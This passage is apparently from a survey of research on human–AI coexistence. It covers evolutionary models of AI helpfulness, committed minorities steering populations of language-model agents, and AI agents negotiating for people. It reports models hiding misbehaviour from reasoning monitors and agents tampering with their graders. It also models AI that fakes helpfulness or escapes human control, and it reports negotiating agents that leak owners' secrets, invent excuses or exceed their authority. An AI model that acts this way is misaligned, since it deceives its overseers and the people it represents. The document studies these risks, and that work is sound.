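Species can also coexist without cooperating. If two species need the same scarce resource and nothing else limits them, the one that can survive on less of it normally drives out the other. Both can persist if each limits its own growth more than the other's. This can happen when they eat different foods, or when predators concentrate on whichever species is more common. People and AI systems both need land and energy, so people could not count on coexisting this way unless something reserved enough land and energy for them.

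### Natural selection among AI systems

Natural selection requires only variation, inheritance, and differences in how often each variant gets copied, so it can act on nonliving things. AI systems meet these conditions at least roughly. Developers train models in different ways, new models reuse data and methods from earlier ones, and successful models attract money and computing power for more copies.

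In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that this process will favour selfish AI. Suppose some companies tell their agents never to break the law, and others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent has slightly more options, so it will tend to earn more, and competitors will copy it. No developer has to want a selfish agent for this to happen. Hendrycks also expects selection to be fast, because AI systems that modify their own code could pass through several generations in minutes.

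In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on people to exist. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to work out when that would be true. The argument depends on whether selfishness is still an advantage after accounting for fines, lost customers and repairs that nobody wants to carry out.

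### Helpfulness as insurance

In the model, a lineage is a group of AI copies that inherit the same way of behaving, such as all copies of one model family and its successors. They may share weights (the numbers that training produces), hardware and suppliers, so a corrupted update or a power failure can affect all of them at once. People then decide which copies to restore. If the wholesaler's staff had time to reinstall only some of its agents after such a failure, they might start with those that had treated the farmers well.

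Time passes in cycles of training and deployment, each lasting between three months and a year. In each cycle, a copy either provides a service to people or puts all its resources into producing more copies. Lo and Zhao use the following quantities:

- p is the chance that a shared failure hits the lineage in a given cycle.
- c is the cost of helping, as a fraction of a copy's normal growth.
- s is the accuracy with which people reward helpers. They restore a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s = 1 is perfect and s = 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.
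- r = 2s − 1 is the difference between those two probabilities.
- h_A/h_H is the lineage's capacity to restore its own copies, divided by the capacity that people provide.

Growth multiplies from cycle to cycle, so one huge loss can outweigh many small gains. Suppose p = 0.02 and c = 0.05, with perfect targeting, no self-restoration, and two shared failures in a hundred cycles. A wholly selfish lineage dies out at the first failure. A wholly helpful lineage survives both, but grows 5 percent less in each of the other 98 cycles. A lineage in which 40 percent of copies help loses only 2 percent of its growth in those cycles, but each failure leaves it with 40 percent as many copies as a wholly helpful lineage would keep. After a hundred cycles, it is still about 3.4 times as large as the wholly helpful lineage. Helping people therefore works like insurance against shared failures, and competition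 favours lineages that help enough to survive them without giving up too much growth.

If restoration is the only reward people give and s is above 0.5, the helpful share that competition favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which rises when failures are common and falls when helping is expensive. The formula then subtracts for selfish copies that people restore by mistake and for copies that the lineage can restore without people. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.05, it gives these results:

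| Targeting accuracy s | Self-restoration ratio h_A/h_H | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0 | about 28% |
| 1 | 0.2 | about 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | about 3% |
| below about 0.78 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | above about 0.41 | 0% |

Two moderate weaknesses together remove nearly all the helpfulness. A lineage also loses its reason to help long before it can repair itself as well as people can repair it. In this example, that happens when its repair ability is only 0.41 times theirs.

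Butler's argument does not hold in the model when s = 0.5, meaning that people restore copies without regard to how they behaved. The helpful share is then zero even if every lineage would die without people, because a lineage that keeps people healthy and numerous helps its selfish competitors as much as itself. AI systems could therefore need people and still treat them badly. People need to be able to tell helpful systems from selfish ones and act on the difference.

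People can do much better if they also reward helpers in normal cycles. Suppose each copy that people choose to reward receives extra resources worth a fraction B of its normal growth. Once rB is at least c, competition favours lineages in which every copy helps. With c = 0.05 and s = 0.9, a reward of 6.25 percent is enough. This works even if shared failures are rare and lineages can repair themselves. But the total reward has to grow with the AI population, so people would need to keep control of a matching amount of money, data or computing power.

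### How AI could come to need less rescue

Lineages might invest in their own backups and repair systems. In the example with perfect targeting, each unit of growth that a lineage gives up for helping brings it 20 times the rescue that people provide per copy, or 16 times at s = 0.9. If giving up a unit of growth for backups brings more than this, competition favours lineages that stop helping altogether and put that growth into backups instead. This change would happen all at once when backups become the better option, so no gradual decline in helping would warn people.

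Growth in the AI population alone can have a similar effect. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, each copy gets less of it as the number of copies grows. Suppose the ratio of self-restoration to human restoration starts at 0.05, which supports a helpful share of about 35 percent. If the AI population grows tenfold, the ratio rises to 0.5 and the helpful share falls to zero, even though neither the technology nor people's judgement has changed.

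This dilution applies to technicians' time and spare hardware, but not to a software fix that works for every copy, which is how Lo and Zhao treat repair in another version of the model. A lineage's dependence on people could therefore last longer if a single patch can fix the failures that matter most.

### Who pays for telling helpers apart

A pea plant that cuts off a cheater keeps the carbon it saves, but when a person pays to investigate which AI systems are helpful, everyone benefits from the better behaviour that results. This makes careful rewarding a public good, meaning that people can enjoy it without contributing to it. If the wholesaler pays for a thorough audit before choosing its agents, other wholesalers gain from the pressure on suppliers and have lower costs because they didn't pay for the audit.

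Lo and Zhao model this with two types of people. Careful people give up some of their payoff to target their rewards, and the others reward at random. If both types benefit equally from helpful AI, the careful type dies out, and AI stops being helpful. If careful people keep part of the benefit for themselves, the result depends on how many there are at the start. With p = 0.02, c = 0.05 and no self-restoration, AI is helpful at all only if careful people make more than 55 percent of the restoration decisions, even if they never make a mistake, so adding careful people has no effect until they pass that share.

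In the model, people inherit their type from their parents. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, so inheritance is much too slow to be the main danger. Competition between firms could produce the same result within a few years, since a firm that skips the audit saves money immediately. Societies can also pay for public goods in ways that plants cannot. A government, which the model omits, could fund the audits from taxes or require every buyer to carry them out.

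To withhold anything from AI, people also have to remain able to manage without it. Lo and Zhao assume that staying independent of AI reduces people's growth by 30 percent in normal times but protects them when AI fails. With fifty AI cycles in a human generation and a one percent chance of failure per cycle, selection favours full independence. If the chance falls to 0.2 percent, only about 32 percent of people stay independent, short of the minimum 40 percent needed for people's penalties to outweigh the 20 percent loss from helping. More reliable AI could therefore leave people with less control over it, much as a wholesaler whose agents never fail has little reason to keep its buying team in practice.

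### When some helpfulness is too little

The share of helpful copies that suits AI lineages can be smaller than the share people need to survive. In the model, helpful copies increase the growth of the human population and selfish copies reduce it, and both effects become stronger the more AI systems outnumber people. If this influence has no upper limit, the share needed for human survival is the harm from a selfish copy divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit from a helpful one. If harm and benefit are equal, half the copies have to help, so the 40 percent in the best case above is not enough. If the benefit is twice the harm, a third have to help. The best case meets that requirement, but the 28 percent that remains when people are right nine times out of ten does not.

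Below the required share, people eventually die out if AI can grow fast enough without them, but not if AI depends entirely on people for restoration. In that case, a shrinking human population can repair less, so shared failures cut the AI population back and people recover. Complete dependence therefore protects people from extinction even when it doesn't make AI helpful enough, although the human population may decline repeatedly.

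Chance can also decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with lineages that could partly restore themselves and a repair capacity that grew with the human population. In 52 percent, the helpful share passed the required level within ten human generations, and from then on people and helpfulness supported each other. In one successful run, five shared failures in the first generation slowed AI's growth and gave people time. An unsuccessful run had only one such failure, and AI grew too quickly for people to catch up.

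Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, with restoration as the only reward and no self-restoration. The helpful share was large enough in 2.4 percent of the combinations. This rose to 36 percent when people also gave rewards worth 20 percent of a copy's normal growth. Nobody knows how likely the various values are, so these percentages are not probabilities, but they suggest that everyday rewards matter more than rescue after rare disasters.

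### Why harsh penalties can favour pretence

People can currently act more directly, by withholding computing power or permission to operate from AI systems they judge selfish. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under such penalties. The selfish type ignores the penalties, the compliant type helps, the display type spends resources on looking helpful without helping, and the escape type spends resources on spreading outside human control.

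In the model's example, helping reduces a copy's growth by 10 percent, display by 15 percent and escape by 20 percent, and people misjudge one copy in ten. If the penalty removes 10 percent of a copy's growth, the selfish type grows fastest because helping would reduce its growth more than the penalty does. With a penalty of 30 percent, the compliant type, which really helps, keeps 87.3 percent of its potential growth, against 85 percent for display, 80 percent for escape and 73 percent for selfishness. With a penalty of 90 percent, the compliant type keeps only 81.9 percent, because people sometimes punish it by mistake, and display grows fastest. The compliant type grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent.

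Better evaluation widens this range because people then punish fewer helpful systems. A harsher penalty does not make up for poor evaluation. If faking help took fewer resources than helping, no penalty in this model would make truly helpful systems the fastest-growing type.

Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised AI models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and kept doing it. Lo and Zhao also note that the roughly 1,200 agents in the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Neither case tests the evolutionary model directly, because neither involved competing lineages, but both show that AI systems can find ways to satisfy an evaluation without doing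 what it is meant to encourage.

Good behaviour may not last once controls end. If people lift all penalties and stop distinguishing between helpful and selfish systems, helpful ones can decline quickly. When wholly helpful systems are copied 5 percent less than selfish ones in each AI cycle, and a human generation contains fifty cycles, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8 percent of its starting value within that generation. The decline is much slower if people still favour helpers to some degree. In three such simulations, the helpful share averaged at least 87 percent over the first human generation, although it was falling towards 48, 38 and 20 percent. A society that relaxed its controls and saw little change for twenty years could therefore conclude too early that relaxing them was safe.

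### How well the assumptions fit

The model treats helping people as a cost to AI, but in much of what AI systems do today, helping earns the money that pays for more copies. In the model's terms, paying customers already provide a reward in normal cycles, and that reward may well exceed the cost of serving them. The model fits better when the person who benefits isn't paying, or when the customer can't judge the quality. For example, the wholesaler will notice if its buying agent overpays for lettuce, but it may never find out that the agent has driven a careful farmer out of business.

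Restoration also works differently today. The company that owns a model usually keeps copies of its weights and decides whether to bring it back after a failure. It will probably put revenue ahead of the model's effect on society. Targeting accuracy for the public's interests could then be close to chance, even if the company's staff make every decision themselves. But AI systems mostly can't yet repair data centres or manufacture chips, so their ability to restore themselves is limited.

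Copies of a model may also behave more alike than Lo and Zhao mostly assume. The 40 percent result requires copies to act independently, so that some help while others don't. If all copies of a lineage act the same way in each cycle, competition favours either complete helpfulness or none. In the example with p = 0.02 and c = 0.05, people must then be right at least 92.5 percent of the time to get complete helpfulness, compared with 78 percent to get some helpfulness from independent copies. With perfect targeting, the highest tolerable ratio of self-restoration falls from 0.41 to about 0.09. But if people can meet these stricter conditions, every copy in the lineage helps.

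Nobody has good data on how often a failure might wipe out every copy except those people restore. A value of p = 0.02 means one such failure in fifty cycles, or about once every 12 to 50 years. If cycles lasted only minutes, as Hendrycks expects of AI generations, the chance of a failure in any one cycle would be tiny. If helping still carried a 5 percent penalty per cycle, rescue alone would then support almost no helpfulness.

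How far natural selection will shape AI is also uncertain. Developers choose what to train for and can deliberately discard an undesirable trait, which evolution can't do. Hendrycks replies in effect that competition limits this freedom, because a developer who gives up too much performance loses the market to another. Firms that keep people in charge face partly the same pressure, and here too a rule that applied to all developers would weaken it. More capable AI systems might also notice what people reward and deliberately adjust, without waiting for selection. They could help or pretend to help, depending on how well people can tell the difference.

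### A model that includes governance

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) also starts from mutualism but adds governance to the model. Four quantities change over time: how well people are doing, how developed AI is, how strong and legitimate governance is, and how much conflict there is. In the model, people and AI benefit each other, and governance limits conflict.

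Chakraborty ran the model from 1,225 starting points with different levels of AI development and governance. It ended in coexistence in 52.5 percent of cases, in domination by AI in 40.5 percent, and in a stable state with little benefit to either side in 7 percent. The outcome depended most on the starting level of AI development. Low and moderate levels mostly led to coexistence, and high levels led to domination even where governance started strong. If that carried over to the real world, it would be a reason to set up governance before AI becomes very advanced.

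The standard scenario scored 0.991 for coexistence. Removing governance lowered the score to 0.320, and excessive governance lowered it to 0.352. This apparent support for moderation follows partly from how Chakraborty defines success. The score is high only if AI development is also high, so a society that held AI back and left its people content would still score badly. In the simulation, removing governance led to domination by AI, but excessive governance never did. People who care more about avoiding domination than about developing AI quickly could reasonably prefer too much governance to too little.

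Chakraborty chose the values for illustration rather than fitting them to data, so the percentages are not estimates of real odds. Chakraborty also assumes that governance recovers by itself after a shock. Lo and Zhao's public-good problem is a reason to doubt this, since each person or firm would rather leave the burden of governing to others.

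## How a small minority can steer a large population of agents

People can use rewards and penalties to influence AI systems only while they control something the systems need. People who control very little might still steer a much larger population of agents if the agents copy or have to agree with one another.

Suppose the agents of farms, wholesalers and school kitchens must all use "delivery time" to mean either when a lorry leaves the farm or when it arrives, and either would work. Mismatches waste effort, so each agent uses whichever meaning its recent partners used. If some kitchens' agents always give arrival times, the agents that deal with them most often will switch, and will then lead their other partners to switch too. Researchers use "committed minority" for the agents that never switch, and "critical mass" for the size at which that group converts the rest.

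### Fish, bees and cockroaches

*Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (Couzin, Krause and colleagues, 2005) simulates animals that travel together. Each animal turns away from neighbours that come too close, and otherwise moves towards nearby animals and lines up with them. A few informed animals also have a preferred direction, such as the way to food. The others have no preference and can't tell who is informed.

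Larger groups needed a smaller proportion of informed animals to guide them with a given accuracy. In real honeybee swarms, about 5 percent of the bees can lead the rest to a new nest. When five informed animals in a group of 50 gave more weight to their own direction, the group became more accurate but also more likely to break up.

If AI agents behaved like this, people could keep some influence even when vastly outnumbered. But the followers in the model have no preferred direction of their own. When informed animals disagree strongly about the direction, the group usually follows the larger faction, even when the split is six to five in a group of 100. *Collective animal navigation and migratory culture*, a review by Berdahl, Kao and colleagues (2018), adds that the animals with the strongest preferences can also prevail.

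Cockroaches like to rest in the dark, but they also like company. Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007), in *Social Integration of Robots into Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-Organized Choices*, gave groups of 16 cockroaches a choice between a darker and a lighter shelter. Groups that settled on one shelter chose the lighter one only 27 percent of the time. With 12 cockroaches and four small robots programmed to prefer the lighter shelter, this rose to 61 percent.

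A minority can therefore overcome a mild preference, though not reliably. The robots also stayed longer where they had company, and in the other 39 percent of cases the cockroaches drew them into the dark. The robots had influence only because the cockroaches accepted them, and that acceptance depended on wrapping the robots in paper that carried cockroach scent. People would likewise need AI agents to treat them as partners worth adjusting to.

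### Tipping points among people

A minority faces a harder task when everyone else has already agreed on something. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants each named a pictured face, earning money if they chose the same name and losing money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one.

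In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of 6 percent of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 percent, between 72 and 100 percent adopted it. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name spread only in the one with more. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent, so the threshold in this experiment lay between 21 and 25 percent.

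A model that fits these results shows why the change is so abrupt. People choose the name that would have worked best with the partners they remember, roughly the last 12. Suppose only the confederates use the new name. If they are 15 percent of the group, the chance that they were more than half of someone's last 12 partners is about 0.07 percent. At 25 percent, it is about 1.4 percent, twenty times as high. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch, and above the threshold people switch faster than they return to the old name.

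In this model, the critical share is nearly the same for populations of 20 and 100,000. Steering a million agents would therefore take about 250,000 committed members, which is less encouraging for people than the fish model. The results differ because the majority in this model starts with a shared habit that its members keep confirming to one another. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25 percent to hold everywhere, and earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 percent.

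### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar experiment, called the naming game, with AI agents. A typical population consisted of 24 copies of one language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five interactions, but its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a population.

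The agents still reached general agreement, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. They did so by repeating choices that worked and changing those that failed. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter 99.4 percent of the time after a first success and switched 97.3 percent of the time after a first failure.

Llama 3.1 agents picked the letters Q and M about equally often at first, but all 40 populations ended up agreeing on M. The agents responded slightly differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped, and repeated interaction magnified the difference. Testing one agent on its own would not have revealed this preference.

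Ashery and colleagues then started with populations in which all agents agreed on one letter, and made some agents always use the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Agents in population | To replace M, the favoured letter | To replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
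| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

People could therefore find it very easy to steer agents towards something the agents already favour, but might need a majority to steer them away from it. The exact numbers are weak evidence, because each test had only three to ten runs and used models released in 2023 and 2024.

Critics have objected that the models may only be reproducing what they read about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that populations developed collective preferences even where individual agents had none. Collective preferences also appeared when the researchers reworded the instructions and replaced the letters with random strings.

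### Larger populations and better positions

Running a language model for every move is too expensive for very large populations, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated such populations with simple agents that choose words with probabilities taken from a real model. They found that group size can change collective preferences in ways that differ from model to model. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), a critical reading of this research, notes that populations above a certain size always settle on the same word if they agree at all. That size ranges from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

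In some of these cases, the other word would also be stable, but the population never reaches it unaided. A committed minority could then make a lasting difference, because agents would keep the new word after the minority left. Where the other word isn't stable, people would have to keep the minority in place indefinitely.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups got larger.

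A minority's position in a network can matter more than its size. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, arranged 10,000 simulated agents in networks where each could deal only with certain others. In the most uneven network, a few agents had dozens of partners and about half had only four or five. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 percent when they held the best-connected positions, 16 percent when they were placed at random, and 35 percent when they were at the edges.

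By this measure, a wholesaler that trades with hundreds of farms is far better placed than a school that buys from two. But some tests required far more committed agents than the medians suggest. The average for the best-connected positions was 9 percent, and in 27 of the tests across networks and positions, at least 95 percent of all agents had to be committed. The share also depended on the model and the direction of change. When any agent could meet any other, the median ranged from 0.2 percent for Llama 3.1 to 43.5 percent for QwQ-32B, where the minority pushed against the population's preference.

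### People among agents

Except for the cockroaches and robots, each of these populations had only one kind of member. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed people and AI agents in groups of 24 in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. Over 40 rounds, changing pairs described the same abstract figure, and people earned more when the two descriptions were similar. The people knew that any partner might be an AI agent.

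With three agents and 21 people, the group agreed more closely than people did on their own, and the agents moved towards human descriptions such as "a sitting rabbit". With eight or twelve agents, agreement fell. With 18 agents and six people, agreement was strong again, but the descriptions consisted of terms such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and the ideas behind them came from the agents. People also said they agreed less with the result.

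Those six people were a quarter of the group, about the share that had overturned conventions in the all-human experiment. But they were not a committed minority, since nobody asked them to hold out and they earned more by adapting. The agents were harder to sway because their descriptions were alike from the start and changed less between rounds. When Chen and colleagues told agents in a one-third minority to keep to their own wording, the agents' influence on ideas, relative to their influence on wording, roughly doubled, and overall agreement fell by almost 10 percent. The experiment tested only one group per condition, with a single figure, so other groups might behave differently.

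Agents may also fail to pick up people's conventions. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people developed shared descriptions, and so did pairs of AI systems, but mixed pairs did not, even when the AI systems wrote messages about as long as people's. None of these experiments placed people who refused to yield among a majority of AI agents, which would most directly test whether this method could work for people.

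### The price of holding out

Members of a committed minority lose out while they try to influence the rest. With the points used in the naming game, a committed member of a 25 percent minority matches a quarter of its partners and loses an average of 12.5 points per interaction, while a member who goes along with the majority gains 62.5. A firm that held out this way would fall behind its competitors, but its losses would end if the population tipped and the new convention was stable, unlike the recurring burden of having people approve every decision. If the minority stayed just below the threshold, it would keep losing and change very little.

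As with careful rewarding, the new convention benefits everyone who prefers it, including those who never held out for it. People would therefore need a way to share the burden of holding out, or a reason to hold out anyway.

### When the majority has something to lose

In most of these experiments, the majority doesn't care which option wins, as long as everyone chooses the same one. Centola and colleagues calculate that people with some attachment to the old convention would need only a slightly larger minority to convert them. A large stake is different. Suppose an agent in the naming game earns a bonus of b points every time it uses the old name, whether or not its partner does. If x is the share of its partners who use the new name, switching pays only if

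x > 1/2 + b/300

Without a bonus, the agent should switch once more than half its partners have done so. With a bonus of 60 points, it should wait until more than 70 percent have. If it remembers 12 partners, the chance that a 25 percent minority alone makes up enough of them to justify a switch is 1.4 percent without the bonus and about 0.04 percent with it. With a bonus of 150 points or more, the agent gains nothing by switching, even if everyone else has switched.

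It may not matter to agents how they state delivery times, but the price matters to a pricing agent rewarded for profit. Much of what people would most want to protect, such as their share of food, land and energy, requires someone else to give something up. A committed minority could help to establish that every offer of lettuce names the farm it came from, provided this costs almost nothing, but it would have much less chance of persuading agents to pay that farm more.

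A minority with a strong need can sometimes lead a majority that has little at stake. *Differences in Nutrient Requirements Imply a Non-Linear Emergence of Leaders* (Sueur, Deneubourg and colleagues, 2010) used data on macaques in a model where the neediest animal decides what the group does next. In groups of ten with different needs, one animal made between 38 and 95 percent of the decisions. But the model assumes that the others follow because they gain from staying together, and AI agents might gain nothing from staying with people.

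In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) studied people who had to weigh their own benefit against pressure to conform. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), their results show that measurable features of a group can predict its tipping point. Similar tests with AI agents could vary the bonus for keeping the old convention. However, language models still behave inconsistently in social simulations, according to the 2026 paper.

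### A method open to anyone

Passaro and colleagues treat committed minorities mainly as a security threat. An attacker can steer the population by placing ordinary agents with fixed preferences in well-connected positions, without breaking into any agent or falsifying any message. Centola and colleagues mention research on the Chinese government's use of small groups who anonymously join social media and steer discussion away from grievances. The Annenberg School for Communication warns in *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* that a committed minority can also spread bullying and public outbursts of racism.

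A hostile group could use the same method, and people would have no built-in advantage over it. If the larger faction wins, as in the fish model, whoever can afford more agents starts with an advantage, because copying a committed agent is much easier than persuading another person to hold out. A thousand committed agents could belong to a thousand school kitchens or to one company. To keep the company from outnumbering the kitchens, someone would have to limit how many agents each owner can bring in, and that requires control over the infrastructure agents use to join.

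## People represented by their own AI agents

Whoever can afford the most agents has an advantage when the number of agents decides the outcome, but people might not need many agents if each of them had a capable one. If the small dairy that lost the wholesaler's contract had had such an agent, the agent could have noticed the rising insurance premium, offered a cheaper delivery schedule and approached other buyers, all within seconds. The dairy's owner would only have had to tell her agent what she wanted, without keeping up with the other agents herself.

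Tom Davidson expects AI to invest for people without slowing them down. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he extends this idea to politics, suggesting that giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests could fix many problems of overseeing a government. Both ideas assume the AI is loyal, so they depend partly on whether aligned AI removes the problem of disempowerment, which is disputed.

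They also depend on how well representation works. The dairy's owner has to turn her wishes into instructions. Her agent has to interpret them, bargain with another agent and then tell her truthfully what happened. Researchers have found errors at each of these steps.

### From wishes to instructions

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models trade their belongings for a week. Each had a budget of $100 and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then bargained in ordinary language on a workplace messaging system, and the employees could not step in. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later swapped the goods.

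Short interviews leave gaps in what an agent knows about its owner. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another invented a house move to explain why it had been slow to reply. Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set.

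Other evidence suggests that instructions do matter. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that the results varied more than when people negotiated with each other directly. Delegation may therefore preserve or widen the differences between skilled and unskilled negotiators, even if everyone uses the same model.

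What people tell their agents about their finances can affect how hard the agents bargain. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Buyers' agents with generous budgets settled sooner, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points. Part of this gap is automatic, because a budget below the retail price rules out a full-price deal. But some agents with large budgets told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price.

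Agents negotiate better when they can consult their users. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations in which an agent either received a written statement of its user's preferences or could consult the user, played by another language model. Agents that could consult throughout earned 13.7 percent more on average than those given the written statement. Agents whose users took part only at the start earned 7 percent more, and those whose users always replied "I'll leave it to you" earned no more. The preferences were the same in each case, so the gain probably came from the users' guidance. But the dairy's owner can't discuss every offer if her agent negotiates a thousand times a day.

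Consultation also made agents more likely to present a user's flexible preference as a fixed demand. The share of negotiations in which this happened rose from 2.9 to 17.4 percent. One user called a price a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the price was non-negotiable. If the dairy's agent did this, the dairy could lose a contract that its owner would gladly have accepted.

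### What agents give away

Developers train chatbots to help the person they are talking to, but an agent negotiating for someone is talking to the other party. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, illustrate this with a woman asking $15,000 for a used car. She tells her agent to keep her $12,000 minimum secret, but the agent reveals it when the buyer asks for the lowest price she would take. The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash, and the agent accepts and adds that the seller seems motivated.

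Li and Shi tested 13 models in situations like this. Nine failed the person they represented in at most 19.5 percent of tests. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused that person's reasonable requests, such as to summarise her own notes. Better instructions and further training reduced either leaks or refusals but increased the other.

Revealing a limit can wipe out everything an agent might have gained. If r is the worst deal a person would accept, v the deal reached and v* the best deal available, the share of the possible gain that the agent captures is

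(v − r)/(v* − r)

Suppose the dairy's owner would accept as little as 45 cents a litre and the best available price is 55 cents. If she sells at 52 cents, she gets 70 percent of the possible gain. A buyer who knows her minimum can offer 45 cents and refuse to go higher, which leaves her with none of the gain.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested how revealing a client's limit affects a negotiation, using a scripted opponent that exploited any limit it learned. A simple rule-based agent that kept the limit secret captured 70 percent of the possible gain on average. When Liu added one sentence that revealed the limit, the average fell to zero. In another test, a language model negotiating with an internet provider asked for a $165 credit but mentioned that its client would accept $145, and the deal closed at $145.

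Agents running on 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, revealed the person's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. In 48 percent of the agreements they reached, the agents broke at least one duty to the person they represented, by revealing a secret, exceeding their authority or accepting too little. When the person tightened the limit partway through, 13 percent of later agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

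These results may overstate the losses from today's best agents. Liu did not test the leading commercial models and ran the models he did test with little or no reasoning. The scripted opponent also bargained harder than current AI negotiators, which often fail to use the other side's limit even after learning it. But businesses have a strong incentive to build agents that do use it.

Training could help agents stay loyal to the people they represent. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define loyalty as withholding information the other side could exploit and resisting information meant to manipulate the agent's decision. They trained a small model to do both against an AI opponent, and it did no worse afterwards on unrelated tests of mathematics and narrative reasoning.

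People can't judge their agents just by whether a deal went through. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, agents that scheduled meetings and bought products for users completed nearly all the tasks but often got users a much worse result than was available.

### Stronger and weaker agents

The dairy's agent might be loyal and still lose to a better negotiator. Zhu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, then a strong model, with weaker ones. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, buyers got an average discount of 6.1 percent off the retail price. The discount fell to 3 percent when the much weaker GPT-3.5 was the buyer and rose to 17.4 percent when GPT-3.5 was the seller. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, more capable models likewise realised more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided deals that left their side worse off.

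Average sale prices were 14 percent lower when GPT-3.5 was the seller than when DeepSeek-R1 was both buyer and seller. Profit could fall by much more. A shop that pays $80 for an item and sells it for $86 instead of $100 loses 70 percent of its profit.

Anthropic tested the same question with real people and goods. It ran four versions of its market in parallel and did not tell employees until the end which one counted or how they differed. In two versions, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price in the market was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

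People hardly noticed the difference between the agents. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. The sample is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus. These employees could at least compare both sets of results, whereas most customers will never see what a better agent would have got them.

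If everyone got a better agent, much of the advantage would cancel out. Anthropic estimates that switching from Haiku to Opus raises the price by $2.68 when the seller does it and lowers it by $2.45 when the buyer does, so the price would rise by only about 23 cents if both switched. Each person still has a reason to pay for a better agent, although they mostly gain at the expense of people who can't. Better agents could still benefit both sides by finding trades that weaker ones would miss.

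### First offers and manipulation

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. Customers wanted particular dishes or repairs, along with extras such as outdoor seating. They valued a complete order at twice its average price and an order missing anything they had asked for at zero.

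When agents received a list of the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Getting 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

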